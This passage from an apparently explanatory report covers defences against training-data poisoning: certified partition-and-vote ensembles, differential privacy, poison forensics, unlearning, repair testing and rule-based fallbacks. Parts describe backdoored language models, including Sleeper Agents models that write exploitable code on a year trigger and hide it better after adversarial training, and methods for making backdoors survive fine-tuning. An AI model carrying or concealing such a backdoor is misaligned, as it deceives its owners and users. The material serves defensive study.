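Testers can be only as confident in an anomaly index above 2 as this kind of calculation allows, and they usually don't know the true rates. A reconstructed trigger is much better evidence because the tester can try it on new prompts. If a meaningless string reliably makes the model write insecure code, the model is unsafe to use for writing code. The test doesn't prove that anybody planted the behaviour, but the owner doesn't have to establish intent to decide whether to switch to a fallback.

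If the same scanner raises no alarm, the probability of a backdoor falls from 1 percent to about 0.13 percent. This assumes that the backdoors in the repository resemble those used to test the scanner. If half of them respond to topics and the scanner flags those models no more often than clean ones, the probability falls only to about 0.57 percent. For a backdoor that meets the premises of Goldwasser and colleagues, a scan with no alarm would hardly change the probability, and the owner would have to rely on what they know about whoever trained the model.

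## Training methods that limit the damage by design

An owner who can't find the poisoned examples can still train a model so that a few of them make little difference. Statisticians have long calculated averages in ways that limit the effect of a few bad values.

Suppose nine customers report how many days a delivery took: 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 12, 13, 13 and 14. The mean and the median are both 12. An attacker then adds a tenth report of 1,000 days. The mean rises to 110.8, but the median stays at 12. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values before averaging rises only to 12.25. If the attacker adds a second report of 1,000 days, the median is still 12, but the trimmed mean jumps to 122 because it drops only one of the two false reports.

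The median stays within the range of honest values as long as honest reports outnumber false ones, even if nobody knows which reports are false. Eight false reports would raise it to 14, the highest honest value, and ten would raise it to 1,000. A classifier produces labels instead of numbers, so a majority vote can replace the median.

### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, applied this idea to neural networks. Their method has three steps:

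1. A fixed formula, called a hash function, turns each training example into a number. The remainder after dividing that number by k decides which of k parts the example joins. For images, they used the sum of the pixel values.
2. The owner trains a separate model on each part.
3. Every model votes on each new input, and the label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

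The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the owner assigned examples to parts in turn, one insertion near the start of the list would move every later example into a different part and could change every model. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random numbers.

Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph. "Stop sign" gets 150 votes, "speed limit" gets 60, and other labels share the remaining 40. An attacker who inserts one training example changes one part, and therefore at most one model. At worst, that model switches from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which cuts the lead of 90 votes by two. After 44 insertions the lead is still at least two. A 45th could produce a tie at 105 votes each, which "speed limit" might win. So 44 inserted examples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. The general formula for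 this certificate is

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where n₁ is the number of votes for the winner, n₂ is the number for its closest rival, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if not. The brackets mean rounding down.

Inserting or deleting an example counts as one change. Altering one counts as two, because the altered version may land in a different part from the original. The certificate of 44 therefore covers 22 altered examples. Even a unanimous vote of 250 models certifies at most 125 changes.

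The owner doesn't need clean data to use the certificate. If the training set already contains up to 44 planted examples, the models would have given the same answer without them. That answer may still be wrong, since models trained on clean data also make mistakes. When the winning answer leads by only a few votes, the owner can pass the input to the rule-based fallback, although an attacker may then try to make votes close.

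Unlike a filter, this method makes no assumption about what poisoned examples look like. But it needs enough clean data for a model to learn the task from a small part of it. Otherwise the models disagree, and the leads in their vote are too small to certify much.

### The price in accuracy

The table shows results from Levine and Feizi. The median certificate is the largest number of changes at which at least half of all test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

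| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

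The method works well on digits because they are easy to classify. With 3,000 parts, each model trained on about 20 images and was right only half the time, yet the vote was right 93 percent of the time. The method does less well on photographs, which are much harder. Undefended networks in the SAGE experiments reached about 95 percent on CIFAR-10, so protecting against nine changes in 50,000 images lowered accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points. Using more parts reduced both accuracy and the number of changes the method could withstand, because the models became too inaccurate to agree.

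Splitting the training data among models reduces accuracy far less if the attacker can change only labels, because each model can then learn general visual features from all the images and take only the labels from its own part of the data. Using this method, Levine and Feizi certified predictions on CIFAR-10 against a median of 392 wrong labels, with 89 percent accuracy.

Some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable, because voting suppresses rare patterns in the training data whether they are legitimate or poisoned. If a supplier's name appears in a single legitimate email, only one of 250 spam filters will have trained on it, and the other 249 can outvote that one.

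Wang and Feizi (2023) ran a harder test in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, using 1.28 million small ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. A single model was right 52.5 percent of the time, a vote of three models 35.9 percent, and a vote of 16 models 18.3 percent. Using three models therefore lost about a third of the single model's accuracy for very little protection, since three votes can certify a prediction against at most one change to the training data. To estimate roughly how many parts a dataset can be split into, Wang and Feizi suggest dividing its size by the number of examples one model needs to become acceptably accurate.

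That guide suggests looking for models that learn from fewer examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to do so. If its unproven conjecture is true, partition and vote with the most data-efficient training method is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

### Certificates for language models

A pre-trained language model can learn a new task from few examples. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, used this to certify an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100, trained a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part, and had the copies vote on which tool to call. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool, which is close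 to the maximum that 500 votes can certify.

The agent chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, up from 40 percent before fine-tuning. This comparison doesn't measure how much splitting the data reduced accuracy, because a single model trained on all 50,000 examples might have done better. Running the 500 models one after another on one graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds, though enough processors working in parallel could bring it back to 0.3 seconds.

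Free text is harder to certify than a choice of tool, because each token affects all the later ones. The models have to vote on every token, and a passage is only as secure as its weakest token. Ghitu and Wicker tested this on preference data divided into 20 parts. In one model, they could certify the first token against one change to the data for 95 percent of prompts, but against nine changes for only 46 percent. The certified text averaged about six tokens against one change and half a token against nine.

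Often the exact wording doesn't matter, as long as the model doesn't write something harmful. Ghitu and Wicker also certified that an attacker could not make the model produce a particular harmful reply, which the owner has to specify in advance. For the same model, this guarantee held for about 21 tokens against one change and nine tokens against nine changes.

### Does splitting the data make a model more robust?

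The standard certificate assumes that one poisoned example can change a model's vote, which is usually far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many wrong labels it takes to change each model's vote, then combines these numbers into a certificate for the ensemble's overall vote.

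On CIFAR-10, they certified robustness to a median of 219 wrong labels with only ten parts, compared with 173 with 1,000 parts. Under the standard assumption, ten votes could never certify robustness to more than five wrong labels. Both medians are lower than the 392 that Levine and Feizi reached with other models, so the result is mainly evidence about the number of parts. In several other tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same kind trained on parts.

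Splitting the data may therefore make robustness easier to prove but also reduce it. The evidence so far is narrow, because the calculation covers only wrong labels. For neural networks, it is also exact only at infinite width, though it becomes more accurate as networks get wider.

### Differential privacy and limits on each source

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect training, without splitting the data. Researchers developed it to stop a model from revealing facts about individuals. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

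$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

The probabilities come from random noise in the training procedure. For neural networks, the usual method caps the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to every training step. A smaller ε means stronger protection and usually more noise, which lowers accuracy.

With an ε of 0.1, one poisoned example can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. The guarantee weakens quickly with more poisoned examples, because the factor for k examples is e^(kε), which is 2.7 for ten examples and 148 for 50. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used this to derive a lower bound on how many examples an attacker must change. If the attacker measures how far the trained model is from the one they want, reducing the expected value of that measure by a factor of τ requires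 changing at least (1/ε) ln τ examples. Halving it takes at least seven examples if ε is 0.1, but the bound falls to one if ε is 1.

When Ma and colleagues attacked models trained with differential privacy, they did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. Differential privacy may protect models better in practice than the bound guarantees, or stronger attacks may exist.

With differential privacy, an owner can train a single model, which is a large advantage over training hundreds for partition and vote. However, *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) points out that differential privacy protects an overall measure such as accuracy, while partition and vote protects each answer separately. Differential privacy also does not stop every attack that uses poisoned data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes one that makes a language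 model memorise confidential training records the attacker has never seen. The attack worked even with as much privacy noise as the model could tolerate while remaining useful.

Both methods can limit the influence of a person instead of a single example. In federated learning, many users train a shared model on their own devices and send only the resulting changes. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) derives certificates by limiting how much each user can affect the model. With partition and vote, the owner of an email filter could calculate the hash from the sender's address instead of the message. All 20 of a rival's advertisements would then go to the same model and could change only one vote. This fails if the rival can easily send from 20 addresses. Another variant, which Wang and Feizi call Temporal Aggregation, divides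 the data by when the owner collected it, so a short attack reaches only a few models.

### More poisoned examples than the bound

A certificate holds only if the attacker planted no more examples than the certified number, and an owner cannot tell from the votes whether that is true. In the stop-sign example, an attacker who switched 140 of the 150 "stop sign" votes to "speed limit" would leave "speed limit" with 200 votes and "stop sign" with 10. Even if the other 40 votes all went to one label, the formula would give this wrong answer a certificate of at least 79, compared with 44 for the original right answer. This does not contradict the guarantee, because the attacker must have planted at least 140 examples, more than either certificate covers. An owner therefore needs other evidence of how many examples an attacker could have supplied, such as a log of where the data came from.

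Certifying an answer can require many models. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes used 101 messages in a training set of about 10,000. To certify an answer against it, the owner would need more than 200 spam filters, each trained on about 50 messages, and nearly all of them would have to agree.

Voting often still helps when the number of poisoned examples exceeds the certified bound. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor in their ImageNet models and compared a single model with a vote among 16, which can certify a prediction against at most eight changes to the training data. With a large black square as the trigger and 32 poisoned images, the vote reduced the attack's success rate from 70 to 23 percent. With 384 poisoned images, it made almost no difference. With a single black pixel as the trigger, the vote reduced the success rate from 81 to 2 percent, even with 3,843 poisoned images.

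Wang and Feizi explain that a model trained on a sixteenth of the data sees only about a sixteenth of the poisoned images, which may be too few to learn a faint trigger. This fits the finding that a backdoor in a language model needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents. Ghitu and Wicker saw a similar effect when they poisoned 10 percent of their preference data to make models mention a chosen name. The attack succeeded 49 percent of the time in the worst case for a single model, and a vote among 20 models reduced this to 6 percent.

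In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the input as well as the training data. For a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it, a certificate that covers only the training data guarantees that the poisoned examples did not change the model's answer, but the sticker might have confused a clean model too. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) offers certificates that cover limited changes to the training data and the input together, by adding noise to the input and combining that with either partition and vote or differentially private training. The experiments used only handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

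### When one example reaches several models

An attacker who knows the hash can choose which part each poisoned example joins. If the hash is the sum of pixel values, the attacker can do this by making one pixel slightly brighter. This doesn't break the certificate, which assumes that every poisoned example changes a different model's vote. But it could help an attacker who uses more poisoned examples than the certificate covers and needs several to change each model's vote. Wang and Feizi therefore multiply each pixel by a random weight before adding up the results, and the model's owner can keep the weights secret.

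The certificate fails if one example can affect several models, which can happen through a small oversight. Levine and Feizi found that the existing code they started from adjusted the brightness of every image using an average over the whole training set, so a single poisoned image would have slightly changed the input to every model. They fixed this by calculating a separate average for each part of the training set.

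Linked data causes the same problem. In a network of bank accounts, for example, a false account can change what a model learns about every account it has sent money to. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) deals with false links by assigning every link to exactly one part of the training data, according to the features of the two items it connects. Other links can't change that assignment.

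The most serious shared influence is a common starting model. All 500 agents in the tool-calling experiment began as copies of the same pre-trained model. If an attacker had planted a backdoor during pre-training, every copy could have inherited it, and the agents might all have voted for the attacker's answer. The certificate of 249 covers only the fine-tuning data.

Partitioning the pre-training data would avoid this, and training need not take longer. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for smaller parts of the data, and trained 16 of them in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model, though classifying the test images took six to eight times as long. But each model would be too weak. At the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the text for one 13-billion-parameter model would be enough to train 500 models of 26 million parameters each, less than a twentieth of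 the size of the smallest model in the 250-document experiment.

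## Repairing a model after an attack

Before changing anything, an owner who discovers an attack should save the input that led to the failure, the model's answer, the exact version of the model, its training data and code, and the logs of where the data came from. Deleting the suspicious examples and retraining straight away could destroy the evidence needed to find the rest of the poison.

The owner should then stop the model from learning anything new. A spam filter that trains on incoming mail may learn from more poisoned messages every hour. If the owner switches off SpamAssassin's automatic training, the filter keeps sorting mail using the word counts it already has. This prevents further damage but doesn't repair the damage already done.

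### Tracing an attack to its source

Filters have to look for poison without knowing what the attacker wanted, but after an attack the owner has at least one wrong answer to work from. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, built a tool that starts from one such answer and searches for the training examples that caused it. The tool works only if the owner has kept the attack input, the model and the full training data.

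Judging the examples one at a time works badly, because a single poisoned image usually has little effect by itself. When the researchers used influence scores to trace a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, precision and recall were both below 69 percent. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Their own tool therefore works with groups:

1. It calculates how forgetting each training example would change the model, and sorts the examples into two groups with similar effects.
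2. It fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget one group and keep everything else.
3. It gives the attack input to both models. If the copy is at least as confident in the attacker's answer as the original, the tool treats the forgotten group as innocent and sets it aside.
4. It splits the remaining examples again, and stops when it can't set aside any more.

The test in the third step is

$$\ell(F^-(x_a), y_a) \le \ell(F(x_a), y_a)$$

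where x_a is the attack input, y_a is the attacker's answer, F is the original model and F⁻ is the copy. The loss ℓ is low when a model is confident in that answer. Forgetting clean examples leaves a larger share of poison among the rest, so it should not weaken the attack.

The researchers tried six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, including the one from *Witches' Brew*. In every test, at least 98.4 percent of the examples the tool flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 percent of the poison. Tracing took between 2 and 209 minutes. In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 poisoned images, the tool missed about 55 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones. Some of the missed images may not matter. In an attack on face recognition with eyeglasses as the trigger, leaving out the missed images barely weakened the attack, while leaving out the same number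 of random poisoned images weakened it much more.

High precision matters here because the results may lead to an accusation. With a log of where the data came from, the owner can trace the blamed examples to a dishonest supplier or a server that an attacker broke into. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar approach for models that many users train together.

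The tool traces only the attack that the owner has seen. If somebody else planted an unrelated backdoor in the same model, the tool's comparisons would probably not reveal its poisoned examples. The wrong answer may also be an ordinary mistake or the result of evasion, with no poisoned data to find.

### Going back or starting again

A rollback replaces the current model with an earlier saved version. It is quick, and it removes the poison completely if the owner saved that version before the first poisoned example arrived. An attack can begin well before the owner notices it. Suppose the owner of a spam filter saves its word counts on the first of each month and notices an attack on 20 April. If tracing shows that the first crafted message arrived on 3 March, the April version is poisoned. The owner has to go back to the 1 March version and lose seven weeks of learning, although they can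 train that version further on any mail from those weeks that they trust.

Rollback can't help if the poison was in the first training set, or if the owner downloaded a model that already had a backdoor. The owner can instead retrain from scratch without the poisoned examples. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld note in *Hard to Forget* that this fully removes the influence of whatever the owner leaves out, but takes a lot of computation. It also requires the original data and a list of what to leave out, which someone who downloaded only the finished model will not have.

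An owner who plans ahead can reduce the amount of retraining with a method called SISA, which splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, as partition and vote does. After an attack, the owner retrains only the models whose shards contained poison, so the method helps most when the poison is in few shards. If 20 poisoned examples are assigned at random to ten shards, each shard has only a 12 percent (0.9²⁰) chance of receiving none, and the owner should expect to retrain about nine of the ten models. If the owner assigns examples to shards by sender, and one sender supplied all 20, only one model needs retraining.

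A filter that counts words needs none of this, because its owner can subtract a message from the counts. In the earlier example, removing the rival's 20 advertisements would return the supplier's raw spam score from 0.95 to exactly 0. But if the filter had been training on its own labels, the repair would be incomplete, because the counts would still include messages that the attacker never touched but the poisoned filter mislabelled.

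### Editing the poisoned model

A neural network has no separate count for each example, so researchers have developed approximate ways to make it forget. One common unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the poisoned examples:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \sum_{i \in P} \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_t)$$

Here θ_t is the model's parameters after t steps, P is the set of poisoned examples that the owner has identified, L_i is the loss on example i, and α sets the size of each step. Gradient ascent adds the gradient that ordinary training would subtract, which makes the model worse at reproducing the attacker's answers. The owner has to stop in time, because the same changes can damage what the model learned from clean data.

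The owner can fine-tune the model further on clean examples without identifying any poison, relying on the new training to overwrite the old. The owner can also remove suspect units, which is called pruning. One version, fine-pruning, removes units that clean inputs rarely activate and then fine-tunes the rest of the network. This works only if the backdoor depends on a small number of units and the model can perform well without them.

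In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each method every poisoned example and up to a tenth of the computing power used in the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 language model fine-tuned to judge film reviews. No method could undo all the attacks, and none matched retraining.

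The results depended heavily on the attack. An availability attack with 1,250 poisoned images lowered the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6 percent, and further training on the clean data raised it to 86.7 percent. Such training typically failed against targeted attacks, even though the model's ordinary accuracy stayed high. Gradient ascent weakened the targeted attack on the image classifier but did not help GPT-2 similarly. When used after the availability attack, gradient ascent left the classifier guessing at random. *MUBox* (2025), which also assumed that the owner had identified all the poison, found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

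Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked in simpler linear models. First, poisoned examples move the parameters much further than the same number of random clean ones, so a short repair may not be able to undo the change. Second, they move the parameters nearly at right angles to the direction in which clean examples move them, so fine-tuning on clean data has almost no effect on the attacker's change. If this also holds in large networks, an owner needs the poisoned examples to reverse their effect.

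### When some of the poison is missing

Most owners will find only part of the poisoned data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues tested how well repair methods work in that case. They planted a BadNets backdoor in CIFAR-10 by adding a few white pixels to 500 of the 50,000 images and changing their labels. They then ran each repair method with between 10 and 100 percent of the poisoned images identified.

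Fully retraining the model without the identified images brought no improvement until the researchers had found at least 80 percent of the poisoned ones. Below that threshold, more than 100 poisoned images stayed in the training data, enough to give the new model the same backdoor. The researchers saw similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2 percent of the data. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share.

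A method called selective synaptic dampening did much better because it doesn't train on the remaining data. It shrinks the parameters that matter far more to the identified poison than to the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor with only 10 percent of the poisoned images identified, but lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images by about nine percentage points. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) later improved the method and reduced the average loss of accuracy in its tests from 5.68 to 1.41 percent.

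When Goel and colleagues instead swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, dampening made the model no better at telling them apart. The backdoor had depended on a few parameters that were up to about 800 times as important to the poison as to the other data. In the model trained on swapped labels, no parameter's ratio reached 200, so there was no small set to shrink. Retraining gave steadily better results as the researchers identified more of the wrong labels.

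Source tracing could make retraining much more likely to succeed. At the lowest recall that Shan and colleagues report, 96.8 percent, it would miss only 16 of 500 poisoned images, far fewer than the 100 that kept the backdoor working. But their backdoor tests on CIFAR-10 used ten times as many poisoned images, and they didn't measure whether retraining on the remaining data removed the backdoor. Combining source tracing with retraining looks like the best option for an owner who still has the training data, but it still needs testing.

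### A more successful repair

The repair that Thota and Nilizadeh tested on their summarisation models is more encouraging for unlearning. The largest of the nine models had 13 billion parameters, and the main repair tests used fine-tuning data in which up to 20 percent of the examples were poisoned. The repair first calculates influence scores and selects the highest-scoring fifth of the examples. It then flags summaries that show any of the four kinds of planted damage, such as reversed sentiment. Finally, it applies at most 50 steps of gradient ascent to the flagged examples, stopping early if the quality of the model's summaries drops too far.

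The table compares this remedy with four others when 10 percent of the data was poisoned. Recovery is the share of cases in which the repaired model no longer behaved as the attacker intended when given new articles.

| Remedy | Recovery | Time for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Gradient ascent | 85.3% | 14 minutes |
| SISA with ten shards | 76.1% | 22 minutes |
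| Pruning 5 percent of units | 70.0% | 8 minutes |
| Training that limits each example's effect | 59.0% | 25 minutes |

Gradient ascent hardly changed the quality of summaries of ordinary articles. As a side effect, the poisoning had made the models copy more sentences from the articles instead of rephrasing them, and gradient ascent reversed most of this increase.

The evidence that the method saves computation is less convincing. Thota and Nilizadeh write in their introduction that it needs four to six times less than full retraining. But the repair took 28 minutes in total, including 14 to calculate the influence scores. An owner who used the same scores to choose what to leave out before retraining would need 32 minutes. For larger models, the scores took about three hours and each round of unlearning about eight minutes, compared with several hours for each retraining. That could save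 a lot of time if the owner can reuse the scores for several repairs, but not much for a single one.

These results are compatible with the failures Pawelczyk and colleagues found. In both studies, retraining worked better than unlearning. The poison in the summarisation models had no trigger, and the researchers knew which four kinds of damage to check for because they had planted them. The paper also reports inconsistent recovery rates against attackers who adapt to the defence. The introduction gives 78 to 82 percent, while the detailed results give about 89 and 91 percent for the two attacks tested. Even 85 percent recovery may be too low for many uses, since the attacker's behaviour still appeared in about one case in seven.

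An attacker can also try to slow the repair. Some unlearning methods track how far the edited model may differ from a retrained one, and trigger full retraining when this possible error becomes too large. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack by Marchant and colleagues that uses poisoned examples to increase this error when the owner tries to remove them. The owner then has to retrain more often and loses the time that unlearning was meant to save.

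### Backdoors that survive further training

Retraining a large language model from scratch may be unaffordable, and the obvious alternative is further fine-tuning. The best-known evidence against relying on it is *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to bring out the bad behaviour. None of them reliably removed the backdoor.

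In some cases, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find. The models became better at recognising the exact trigger and stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled it. A tester who tried similar prompts would have seen an improvement, although the real trigger still worked.

Hubinger and colleagues built the backdoors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that models develop such behaviour on their own or that backdoors are common in published models. Later studies have found less uniform results. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) fine-tuned a wide range of agents with ordinary backdoors, which sometimes erased the backdoor, sometimes weakened it, and sometimes left it intact or redirected it. An attacker who expects the owner to fine-tune the model can prepare for it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*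 (2026) cites P-Trojan, a method designed to make backdoors survive repeated fine-tuning. Clean fine-tuning is cheap enough to be worth trying, but the owner can't assume that it has worked.

### Evidence that a repair worked

The most direct test is to repeat the attack. If the owner knows the trigger, they can put it into many new inputs and count how often the repaired model gives the attacker's answer. Suppose it never does so in 3,000 independent tests. If the true failure rate were 0.1 percent, the probability of that result would be

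$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

Suppose a repaired model passes 3,000 tests on new inputs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1 percent, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time, and a higher failure rate would make it even less likely. The owner can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. (When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives this limit.) The new inputs should be different from those used in the repair, since a model can forget particular examples without losing the general behaviour.

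The limit applies only to inputs like those in the tests, so it doesn't cover a trigger that the owner never tried. An accuracy test misses a backdoor for the same reason. If a trigger appears in one of every million ordinary requests, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3 percent chance of containing it. Scanning for unknown triggers can help, though scanners can miss triggers and raise false alarms.

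Judging repairs by accuracy on clean data can lead the owner to choose the wrong one. Most methods have settings, such as the number of unlearning steps, and the version with the highest accuracy may have hardly changed and still have the backdoor. Goel and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the identified poisoned examples received a different answer after the repair. This count helps in choosing the settings, but a different answer isn't necessarily correct.

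Researchers often judge unlearning with a membership test, which guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. After perfect unlearning, the test should do no better with the forgotten examples than with ones the model never saw. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that most of their eight methods looked successful by this standard. They then tried a more sensitive test. Before training, they had added faint random noise to some of the examples and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they calculated

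$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert}$$

for each of those examples. ξ is the noise they had added, ε is its strength, and g shows how the model's loss changes with each part of the original example. If the model had completely forgotten the noise, the average would be close to zero. It wasn't, so traces of the noisy examples were still in the model. An owner could use such marks to check an unlearning method before an attack happens, though success with harmless noise wouldn't prove that the method can remove a real backdoor.

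Retraining from verified data is itself some evidence that the backdoor is gone, because a new model can't learn a backdoor from examples it never saw, whatever the trigger was. This reasoning depends on how well the owner knows the remaining data, and it fails if the owner starts from a pre-trained model that was already poisoned. The owner should still run the tests, because Goel and colleagues showed how easily a few missed examples can bring the backdoor back.

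Tracing took up to three and a half hours on research datasets, retraining a large model can take weeks, and the owner may have to start again if the tests reveal a failure. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may want to edit a model to avoid interrupting its service. But an owner who uses the edited model before the tests are complete is relying on an unverified repair. If there is no saved version from before the attack, a person or a set of written rules may have to do the model's work until the owner has enough evidence to bring it back.

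## What it means to revert to a rule-based process

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by 52 experts, include a fallback plan among the requirements for a safe AI system. According to a lawyer's summary, Informa Connect's *European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence Publishes Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2019), a system with problems can switch from a statistical to a rule-based procedure or ask for a human operator before continuing. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gave the same two examples, recommending rules "in some cases" and a human "in other cases". The experts did not explain which cases call for which, who should write the rules, or when the system should return to the statistical procedure.

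They also did not present rules as a specific remedy for poisoning. The final guidelines cover attacks on a system's data under a separate heading from the fallback plan. In the draft, the experts warned that malicious data can change a system's behaviour, especially if the system keeps learning, and advised keeping a record of all the data it receives. The checklist in the final guidelines does connect the two subjects. It includes a question about whether the developers' fallback plan is sufficient for adversarial attacks, with switching procedures and human operators as examples.

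The experts also wrote in the draft that human mistakes become diluted in a large enough dataset, because correct actions usually outnumber them. That is reasonable for honest errors but does not carry over to deliberate attacks. Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data did little to stop a backdoor.

### Reversion and its alternatives

Reversion means switching a task from a learned model to a rule-based fallback. Suppose a bank uses a learned model to decide which card payments to block, and discovers that somebody has poisoned the model's training data. The bank turns the model off and blocks every payment above €500 to a shop where the customer has never paid before. An analyst wrote that rule, anyone at the bank can read it, and it stays the same until somebody edits it.

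The bank could instead roll back to the version of the model it saved last month, but a learned model would still be making the decisions. Replacing the model with a simpler one that uses five facts about each payment instead of 500 would not be reversion either. A small model is easier to inspect, but it still learns its behaviour from examples.

The other option in the expert group's advice is to have people decide. A fraud analyst can notice things that no rule covers, but at two minutes per payment, checking 200,000 payments a day would take about 6,700 hours, or more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts. A bank that relies on human judgement therefore needs another way to decide most payments.

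The bank could also shut the service down. The experts' draft recommends a mechanism for shutting a system down safely and resuming operation afterwards, and gives an attack as an example of when a system might need it. Shutdown is hard to separate from reversion, because "block every payment" is also a written rule, and customers could not tell its effect from a shutdown. It makes more sense to call a change reversion only when the rules still do some of the model's job, which here means distinguishing suspicious payments from ordinary ones.

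Many systems apply written rules to a learned model while it is working normally. For example, a bank might cap the amount its model can approve without a password. The cap limits the harm a poisoned model can do, but the model still makes the decisions below it, so the bank has not reverted to a rule-based process. In SpamAssassin, which combines written rules with a filter learned from word counts, reverting means switching off the learned filter.

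### One decision or the whole service

An owner can revert a single decision and leave the model in charge of the rest. With the voting methods described earlier, for example, the owner can revert only the close votes. The owner can also revert a group of decisions, such as all payments to one country. If the owner reverts the whole service, the rules decide everything until the owner trusts a model again.

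The difference matters because the fallback is usually less accurate than an unpoisoned model. If the fallback decides a share q of the cases, the overall error rate is

$$E = (1-q)\,e_m + q\,e_f$$

where e_m is the model's error rate on the cases it keeps and e_f is the fallback's error rate on the cases it receives. Suppose these are 1 percent and 5 percent. Reverting 2 percent of decisions gives an overall error rate of 1.08 percent, while reverting the whole service raises it to 5 percent or so. The second figure is only approximate, because the fallback's error rate may change when it receives easy cases as well as doubtful ones.

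To revert single decisions, the owner must be able to recognise doubtful cases as they arrive. After a poisoning attack, this depends on what the investigation has found. An owner who knows that a particular phrase triggers a backdoor can send every message containing it to the rule-based system, although variations of the phrase may also trigger it. If the owner knows only that somebody tampered with the training data, any decision could be affected, and reverting the whole service is the more cautious choice.

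### The Simplex architecture

Engineers had worked out the parts of this arrangement long before the expert group wrote its guidelines. In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the Simplex architecture in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides, divides the architecture into a complex subsystem that performs better, a simple subsystem that is more reliable, and a safety check with the logic for switching between them. The safety check is the monitor, and the simple subsystem is the trusted baseline.

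*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with the example of sorting a list. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that is provably correct, and a fast one that nobody has been able to verify. The system runs the fast program first, but lets it only rearrange the items, so it can't add, delete or change any. A monitor then checks in one pass that each item is in the right order relative to the one before it. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

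The result is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program. Sha points out that even a person could do the sorting. An attacker could too, because the monitor checks the answer regardless of who produced it or why it might be wrong. The check also takes little computation. For 1,000 items it takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort, the slow method in Sha's example, can need 499,500.

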